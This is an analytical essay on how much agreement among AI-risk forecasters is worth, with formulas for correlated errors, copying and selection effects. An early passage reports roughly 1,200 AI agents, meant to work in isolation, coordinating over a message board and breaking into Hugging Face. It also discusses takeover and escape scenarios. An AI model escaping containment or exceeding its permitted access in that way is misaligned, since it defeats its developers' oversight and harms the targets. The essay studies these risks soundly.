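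The paper's section on power is mostly about people, and nowhere does the paper claim that one AI will end up in charge. It argues that checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly out-think everyone else, and that a state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. GovAI, the policy institute where Chan works, warns more broadly in its summary that modest leads in AI itself could become decisive. In both cases the danger is a human government or company with a decisive advantage, though the paper allows that rivals might keep up if the technology spreads.

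Its passage on losing control comes closer to the cluster. It describes how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work on a set of cyber tests in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the passage, more capable systems might form networks outside their developers' computers that are hard to contain and act against human interests, and in the extreme case people could lose their place in the world or die out. This scenario involves many AIs and no single decisive action.

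A joint paper contains only what everyone will sign, so a belief's absence from a paper with this many authors is weak evidence about what any one of them believes. The authors are not all outsiders, either. Davidson, the gradualist, works at Forethought, and several others work at institutes close to the community. Bengio, Hinton and Russell had also written with Sören Mindermann, the new paper's last-named author, on a 2024 article in *Science* called *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Still, a mixed group agreed in print that something like foom is possible, and argued for urgent action without relying on a singleton or a decisive strike by an AI.

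### The same loop as an economic question

Two weeks earlier, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), most of them economists, had published a study of the same feedback loop, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They say the term "recursive self-improvement" probably comes from Yudkowsky, and they trace the argument behind it to Good. They point out that Good's conclusion doesn't follow if ideas get harder to find or some other input runs short.

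Their basic model has two loops. Better algorithms make the next improvement in algorithms easier or harder to find, and they also make AIs more capable, which helps with finding it. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

(direct effect of algorithms on research) + (effect of algorithms on capability) × (effect of capability on research) > 1

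The total on the left is the exponent *p* in the growth equation given earlier. In a made-up example, the direct effect is 0.4, the effect of algorithms on capability is 0.5, and the effect of capability on research is 0.8. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so growth slows down. If AIs become twice as useful in research and nothing else about them changes, the effect of capability on research rises to 1.6, the total becomes 1.2, and growth speeds up.

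To apply this, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with an index that the research group Epoch computes from many benchmarks. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From AI engineers' reports about their own work, they estimate that the gain per point has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that would make research 2.4 times as productive, short of the fourfold increase needed. They stress that the 9% estimate is rough and has been rising, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

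They also distinguish narrow ability from broad ability. An AI might become superb at finding faster ways to train AIs without improving much at anything else, so AI research could accelerate with little effect on the economy. This objection to the unified view could be tested by measurement. Their definition of an intelligence explosion is also far stricter than Chan and colleagues', since it requires capability to reach infinity in a finite time. Neither definition specifies who would be in control afterwards.

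These economists have ties to the community. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, paid for some of the work, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that houses many AI safety researchers, hosted it. The economists include Philip Trammell, who described how doubters drop out of long arguments, and Basil Halperin, who shared a first prize for a sceptical essay in Open Philanthropy's contest. The paper by Chan and colleagues cites an earlier draft of the economists' paper when it states that AI has not yet reached the threshold, so the two papers share some evidence. Despite their ties to the community, Cunningham and colleagues found that the loop is still too weak. The philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism, had argued in late August in his paper for Forethought that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models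 suggest.

### Sorting the cases

The table sorts people by membership, then by their view of intelligence. Karnofsky is missing because his 2016 account doesn't cover the three beliefs.

| Person | In the community? | Accepts the unified view? | Foom | Singleton | Decisive strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes, a founder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano, 2022 | Yes | Mostly | Possible, without a sudden jump | Doubtful | Good chance |
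| Hanson | Close to it | No | No | No | No |
| Russell | Not at first | Mostly | Possible | Not part of his case | Not part of his case |
| Hinton | No | Mostly | Possible | Several AIs may compete | Fears loss of control |
| Bengio | No | Mostly | Possible | Not part of his case | Thinks defence possible |
| LeCun | No | No | No | No | No |

Beliefs about foom follow the view of intelligence here much better than they follow membership. Robin Hanson spent years among the founding authors but rejected both foom and the idea of a general ability, while Hinton and Bengio came to take foom seriously without becoming members. The outsiders who accept most of the view haven't adopted the belief in a singleton, but neither has Christiano, so today's members don't seem to pass it on automatically. In this small group, that belief goes with Yudkowsky's expectation of a takeoff too fast for anyone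 to copy.

Another case suggests that belief in a singleton depends on a particular picture of intelligence. James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, in *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* (2026), expect an explosion but reject the idea of one mind improving itself until it surpasses everybody. They argue that every earlier leap in intelligence was social and that the next will be too. In rejecting the single mind, they also give up the idea of a single ruler.

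However, the columns of the table are not independent. Our evidence for Christiano's view of intelligence comes from the same list as his forecasts, and someone who has decided that foom is unlikely may go looking for a theory of intelligence to match. The policy institute CSET found a similar pattern among experts on AI research, whose differing forecasts go with different assumptions about how such research works. It warned that, because of these assumptions, new data may not settle their dispute. Both cases show that people's premises fit their conclusions, but not which came first.

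"Membership" could include a person's workplace as well as the AI safety community. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. Perhaps people absorb their colleagues' opinions, or perhaps those who expect an intelligence explosion apply for jobs where it might happen. But company researchers also tend to use new models before the public does, so they may know more.

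Fame also distorts the sample. Newspapers report it when an AI pioneer announces that he has changed his mind, but they don't cover the hundreds of professors who read *Superintelligence* and found it unconvincing. LeCun is a visible skeptic only because he enjoys arguing about it in public. If 3% of a thousand senior researchers became alarmed for whatever reason, there would be thirty impressive converts, whether or not the argument was good.

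The table also has no row for a member who holds all three beliefs but rejects the unified view or has never thought about it, which is the kind of person who would best support the shared source explanation. Such people may be common, but a student who picked up the beliefs from friends has little reason to publish a list of her agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. A comparison based on published statements will therefore mostly find people who worked out their own position.

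## How many independent forecasters the agreement is worth

Suppose fifty people who have studied AI all expect a foom, a singleton and a decisive strike. An outsider might ask how much their agreement should raise her confidence in each forecast, which depends on where the fifty people got their opinions. She might also ask whether the three events would tend to happen together, which depends on how AI works. If they would, the chance of all three is higher than the product of their separate chances. People often confuse these two questions because both involve correlation.

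### From fifty forecasters to three

Part of each forecaster's error is her own, perhaps from misremembering a figure, and part is shared by the whole group. If everyone relies on the same misleading comparison between AI and human evolution, they will all be wrong in the same direction. Averaging many forecasts cancels out most of the individual errors but none of the shared error.

Let *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. Suppose that all *N* forecasters are equally accurate, with an error variance of *σ*², and that *ρ* is the same for every pair. The average of their forecasts then has an error variance of

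*σ*² × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) / *N*

The average of *n* independent forecasters would have an error variance of *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

*n* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

This result comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985). The table shows how quickly the benefit of extra forecasters runs out.

| Forecasters | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.3 | *ρ* = 0.6 |
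|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

At a correlation *ρ* of 0.3, fifty forecasters are worth about 3.2 independent ones. As the group grows, the effective number approaches 1/*ρ*, so adding forecasters can never raise it above about 3.3. Clemen and Winkler describe upper bounds like this as "remarkably low".

*How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) discusses how little one more correlated expert usually adds. Here, a fifty-first member of the same group would raise the effective number by about 0.003. An outsider whose errors were uncorrelated with the group's would raise it by 1, if her forecast were weighted correctly in the average. Even an outsider with twice the error variance would raise it by 0.5.

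Nobody knows *ρ* for forecasts of AI takeover. To measure it, a researcher would need many similar forecasts by the same people and a record of what happened. Experts in other fields often give similar answers. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, and studies in medicine found 0.76 to 0.79. But these seem to be correlations between forecasts, and the formula needs the correlation between errors. The readings of two accurate thermometers are correlated over a year because both follow the temperature, even if their errors are unrelated.

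A group can know a lot even if its effective number is low. Suppose five forecasters with separate evidence discuss it until they all report the average of their original forecasts. Their errors are now identical, so the effective number falls from five to one. But each forecaster is as accurate as all five were together, so the group has lost no accuracy. Some of the correlation within the AI safety community may have this harmless cause, since its members argue with each other so much.

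Discussion does harm when it gives one person's evidence too much weight. In an example from Fernandes (2024), *Combining Combined Forecasts*, three experts forecast 1, 5 and 3, for an average of 3. The expert who said 5 then talks to each of the others, but they don't talk to each other. If each expert now reports the average of the forecasts she knows, the reports are 3, 3 and 4. Their average rises to 3.3 because the 5 has more weight than the other two original forecasts.

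Fernandes found that, among sparse networks, distortion is worst when everyone consults one central person. If ten independent forecasters all consult an eleventh, her original forecast gets 46% of the weight in the average instead of 9%, and the eleven forecasts are worth only about four independent ones. Adding more people around the same centre hardly helps. If the eleven instead sit in a circle and each consults her two neighbours, everyone keeps an equal weight and the average is still worth eleven. Clarke's survey, in which a few names dominated, suggests that opinions on AI timelines spread through a network with several centres.

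### Ten endorsements

The same reasoning applies to yes-or-no claims. Suppose the odds that an AI will foom start at 1 to 1, and ten people endorse the claim. Each is twice as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false, so a single endorsement doubles the odds.

If the ten judged independently, the odds double ten times and reach 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. If nine of them copied the first, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%. Partial dependence gives odds between these two. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives a rule that multiplies the evidence from one expert by the effective number of independent experts. At a correlation of 0.3, ten forecasters count as 2.7 independent ones, so the odds are about 6.5 to 1, or 87%.

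The philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed the extreme case in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once we know the guru's opinion, his followers' opinions add nothing, however many of them there are. For a follower to add something, she must be more likely to agree with the guru when he is right than when he is wrong:

P(she agrees, given that he believes the claim and it is true) > P(she agrees, given that he believes the claim and it is false)

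For a completely obedient follower, both probabilities are 1.

David Coady replied in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that followers also choose whom to follow. If they are good at recognizing experts, their choice is evidence that the guru is one. If a reader decides to trust Yudkowsky after comparing him with his critics for ten years, her trust is some evidence of his expertise, even if she never checks another of his claims. It is much stronger evidence than the trust of a reader who follows her friends.

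Jennifer Lackey, in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), objected that relying on someone doesn't have to be blind. A follower can watch for signs that her source is mistaken and stop believing him if she finds one. Suppose each of the nine followers would always accept a true claim but would catch a false one a tenth of the time. One follower's agreement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If the followers catch mistakes independently, the agreement of all nine raises the odds from 2 to 1 to about 5.2 to 1. If they would all catch the same mistakes, it raises the odds only to about 2.2 to 1.

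In *Belief Dependence* (2019), Zach Barnett asked whether we should have expected the agreement in advance. If we give the same sum to two calculators of the same model, we know beforehand that they will agree, so the second adds no evidence, even though it isn't copying the first. Barnett's question is probably the most useful test for AI forecasts because we can apply it without finding out who copied whom. If we could have guessed a researcher's forecast from her employer and her reading list, it shouldn't change our minds much.

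Even occasional copying can make a large group depend on one person. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, describes a model in which each voter has the same chance of following an opinion leader. Let *p* be the chance that a voter is right when she judges for herself. The majority of a huge group is almost certain to be right only if the chance of following is below 1 − 1/(2*p*), which is about 29% when *p* is 0.7. Above that limit, when the leader is wrong, fewer than half of the voters both ignore him and judge correctly, so the majority is wrong too and the group is no more reliable than he is.

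### Ten people who checked the same argument

Even if the shared view explanation is right, a large group's agreement may be weaker evidence than its size suggests. People who reached the three beliefs by thinking carefully about intelligence didn't copy anyone, but they may still have thought about the same argument.

Condorcet proved that if jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, pointed out that jurors normally hear the same evidence. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, the hair will mislead all of them. An observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and sees ten jurors vote to acquit should expect the eleventh to be wrong too.

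In their model, jurors are independent only in how they interpret the evidence. As the jury grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Even a unanimous jury of ten million may not be enough to convict, depending on how much doubt the court allows.

Suppose ten people all check the same argument for a claim about AI. Here "sound" means that the reasoning contains no mistake, so a sound argument can still leave out something important. The claim is 60% likely if the argument is sound and 20% likely if it isn't. Before anyone checks, the argument has a 50% chance of being sound, so the probability of the claim is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. Each person judges correctly 70% of the time, and all ten say the argument is sound.

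| People who agree | Chance that the argument is sound | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 70% | 48% |
| 3 | 93% | 57% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 59.99% |

Agreement can raise the claim's probability from 40% to at most 60%, and the first three people to check the argument provide most of that increase. Suppose an engineer who has never seen the argument then reports an experiment whose result was twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Her report doubles the odds from 1.5:1 to 3:1, which raises the probability from 60% to 75%, a larger increase than the last nine checkers produced together.

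If a hundred people have carefully read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and found no mistake, we have good reason to think the argument is coherent. We have learned much less about whether AI companies will find a way to make each improvement lead quickly to the next, because the readers had no separate evidence about that. The shared view explanation suggests that people found the argument convincing, which gives outsiders a reason to examine it, but a thousand more readers who agree would hardly make it stronger.

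### Ten believers out of how many?

The value of the ten endorsements also depends on whether anyone else heard the case. Suppose two-thirds of listeners accept it if the claim is true and one-third accept it if the claim is false. Each acceptance then doubles the odds that the claim is true, as before, and each rejection halves them.

A visitor would meet the same ten believers whether ten, twenty or thirty people had heard the case. If ten heard it and all accepted it, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour. If twenty heard it and ten left unconvinced, the acceptances and rejections cancel out and the odds are even. If thirty heard it and twenty left unconvinced, the odds are 1,024 to 1 against.

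Even if the ten forecasters judged independently, so that their effective number is exactly ten, their agreement is still misleading if the people who disagreed have left the group.

Some people leave because they change jobs or find the meetings dull. If they would have left just as often whether the claim was true or false, their departure is not evidence about it. A fair estimate would count only those who left because they found the case weak. Nobody has counted them, so the size of this correction is unknown.

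### How a group came to disagree with everyone else

Philip Trammell, who described this kind of filter, has also discussed when members of a community should trust the community's opinion over outsiders'. He begins with a theorem Robert Aumann published in 1976. Suppose two people start with the same beliefs before seeing any evidence and revise them rationally, and that both know this, know that the other knows it, and so on. They can't knowingly disagree about the probability of an event, because each would treat the other's estimate as evidence and revise their own until the two matched.

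Trammell argues that Mark Zuckerberg's lack of concern about AI is some evidence against Yudkowsky's view. People sometimes dismiss it by saying that Zuckerberg hasn't studied the arguments as closely as Yudkowsky, but Zuckerberg could have become more worried merely on learning what Yudkowsky thinks, and he didn't. This evidence may be weak, but a community that ignores all evidence of this kind will turn into an echo chamber.

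Trammell's solution is to look at how a group came to hold an unusual belief. If its members began with ordinary opinions and changed them after doing research, an observer should move her own belief towards theirs. If they found the idea unusually plausible from the start, she should move towards what everyone else believes.

He gives an example in which half the population are sceptics, who initially think a claim is 33% likely, and half are enthusiasts, who start at 50%. Everyone knows that Ann has done some research, which had an 80% chance of showing nothing, a 10% chance of justifying an increase of 17 percentage points and a 10% chance of justifying an equal decrease. She now says 50%. She may be a sceptic who found evidence for the claim, but she is eight times as likely to be an enthusiast who found nothing. A stranger should therefore raise his estimate by only about two points,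 but a friend who knows that Ann used to be a sceptic can raise his by the full 17.

One commenter objected that effective altruists might also deserve extra trust because they had been right before about ideas that sounded like science fiction. Trammell replied that outsiders can see the same record, so anyone who gives it more weight than outsiders do needs a further reason.

Trammell has also applied his rule to the idea that AI will cause explosive economic growth. Tom Davidson did not strongly believe this a few years before he wrote a long report on it, which suggests that he learned something. But investors had a lot of money at stake and could have read the report. If most of them still disagreed, either reading it wasn't worth their time or Davidson's research doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

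The rule is easy to misapply to the AI safety community as a whole. The community's average opinion could have changed because members learned something or because less worried members left, and only learning would be a reason to trust the new average. The history of one person who changed her mind is therefore more useful here than a chart of the group's average.

### Shared errors among sceptics

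The same discounts apply to people who doubt fast takeover. At a correlation of 0.3, a group of 800 sceptics is worth about 3.32 independent forecasters and a group of 100 believers about 3.26. The group of sceptics is eight times as large but worth only 2% more.

Superforecasters often begin with a base rate, the frequency with which similar events have happened before. New technologies have never caused human extinction, so this method gives a very low risk. That may be the right place to start, but if AI is more like the arrival of a new species than like earlier technologies, everyone who starts there will be wrong in the same way. A former employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, who had asked many professional forecasters about AI risk, recalled that they showed almost no awareness of the arguments that the risk is serious. If that impression is typical, many sceptical forecasts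 are closer to repeated uses of one rule than to independent judgements.

Superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress on AI tests, which is a good reason to doubt the formula's assumption that all forecasters are equally accurate. That record alone doesn't show that their opinions on AI deserve almost no weight, as some people who are worried about AI conclude. Predicting test scores is different from predicting whether an AI could take over the world, and nobody has a record of predicting takeover.

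Forecasters can also share an error because they use the same data. In 2026, many of them relied on METR's measurements of AI's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes successfully 50% of the time. That spring, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* all gave doubling times of about four months for horizons of this kind. All three depend heavily on METR's method of measuring progress, so they count as fewer than three independent estimates.

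A correction METR made in March 2026 lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. With a doubling time of four months, a 20% cut delays the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by nearly six weeks. Believers and sceptics who had extrapolated from the old figures would all have put that date too early by the same amount. A larger error could come from the tasks. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and forecasting foom requires extending the trend far beyond that.

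### Correlated beliefs and correlated events

All of this concerns how much agreement is worth as evidence. The chance that foom, a singleton and a decisive strike will all happen is a different matter. Its general formula is

P(all three) = P(foom) × P(singleton, given foom) × P(strike, given foom and a singleton)

A survey of beliefs doesn't supply the middle term. In the hypothetical population of 10,000 people described at the start, 74% of those who expected foom also expected a singleton, but this doesn't mean that 74% of the possible futures with a foom also contain a singleton. If readers of one astrologer expect rain in both Paris and Tokyo tomorrow, their two beliefs are correlated, but that doesn't make rain in Tokyo any more likely when it rains in Paris.

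The opposite can also happen. Suppose every forecaster thinks that foom has a 30% chance and would make a singleton 80% likely, and that a singleton is unlikely otherwise. They all think the events are closely linked, but because their answers don't vary, a survey would find no correlation between belief in foom and belief in a singleton.

Suppose a policy adviser thinks each of the three events has a 34% chance on its own. To estimate the chance that all three happen, she has to decide how the events themselves are connected. The reason people's beliefs about the events are correlated affects what she can learn from those people, and so how she should do the calculation.

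| What she thinks | Calculation | Chance of all three |
|---|---|---|
| The unified view has a 30% chance of being true. Each event is 90% likely if it is and 10% likely if it isn't | 0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.1³ | 22% |
| People copied the beliefs, and the events are unrelated | 0.34³ | 4% |
| People copied the beliefs, but foom would make a singleton 60% likely, and a strike would then be 50% likely | 0.34 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 10% |
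| She got the figures in the previous row from people who had passed a filter, so she lowers each by ten points | 0.24 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 5% |

The first row is based on the shared view explanation and the possibility that the view is true. If it is true, all three events become likely, so the events are correlated for the same reason as the beliefs. But the adviser still has to decide whether the view would make each event likely. If she expects rivals to copy every improvement, she should use a much lower figure than 90% for a singleton.

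If people copied the beliefs from a shared source, she can't learn anything about the events from the correlation between the beliefs. The events could still be related, since foom might give one AI an enormous lead whether or not anyone on a forum understood why. She has to estimate the conditional probabilities herself, as in the third row.

A filter mainly affects the individual figures, since the people who remain tend to rate each step too highly. In the table, lowering each figure by an illustrative ten percentage points halves the chance that all three steps happen, because the errors multiply.

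A link between the events also makes it more likely that none of them will happen. In the first row, the chance of no foom, no singleton and no strike is 51%, compared with 29% if the events are unrelated. A government that thinks the three risks tend to occur together should therefore expect to face either most of them or very few.

If one view of intelligence does connect foom, the singleton and the strike, a forecaster who accepts all three has mostly made one judgement, about whether that view is true. The common cause raises the chance that all three events happen, but her agreement on them shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

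### Collecting forecasts by source

An organizer who wants to know how much an agreement is worth should ask each person for an independent impression before any discussion, and for an all-things-considered belief afterwards. One commenter on *Independent impressions* suggested that people whose main contribution is sharing their opinions should make a habit of partly ignoring what others believe. This would make their beliefs more useful to the group, though less reliable as a guide to their own actions.

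She should also ask people which arguments, data and authors they relied on most. Many won't know exactly, as Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's account of following Yudkowsky illustrates, but even rough answers can reveal that thirty forecasts depend on the same METR chart.

An organizer who combines forecasts can group the forecasters by source. Suppose 40 of them relied on the same few authors and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, while four others worked separately. The 40 are worth only 1.2 independent forecasters, fewer than the other four. If the organizer averages all 44 forecasts equally, the result is only as accurate as 1.5 independent forecasters. If she first averages the 40, then gives that average about 24% of the weight and each of the others 19%, the result is as accurate as 5.2 independent forecasters. *Aggregating Correlated Estimations with (Almost) no Training* (2023) simulated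 a large correlated group alongside four independent agents. It found that a rule that works best when all agents are independent tends to ignore the four independent ones when the correlated group is large.

An analyst should group forecasters by what they relied on, not by what they concluded. If she groups them by conclusion, she will count everyone who agrees as one source, even when separate evidence led them to the same answer. Some forecasters will belong to several groups, so she should try more than one grouping. If the final estimate changes greatly with the grouping, she should report the range.

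To learn about the events as well as the forecasters, she should also ask how likely a singleton would be if there were a foom, how likely it would be if there were not, and why. Separate estimates of the chance of a singleton and the chance of a foom can't show whether a forecaster thinks one would lead to the other.
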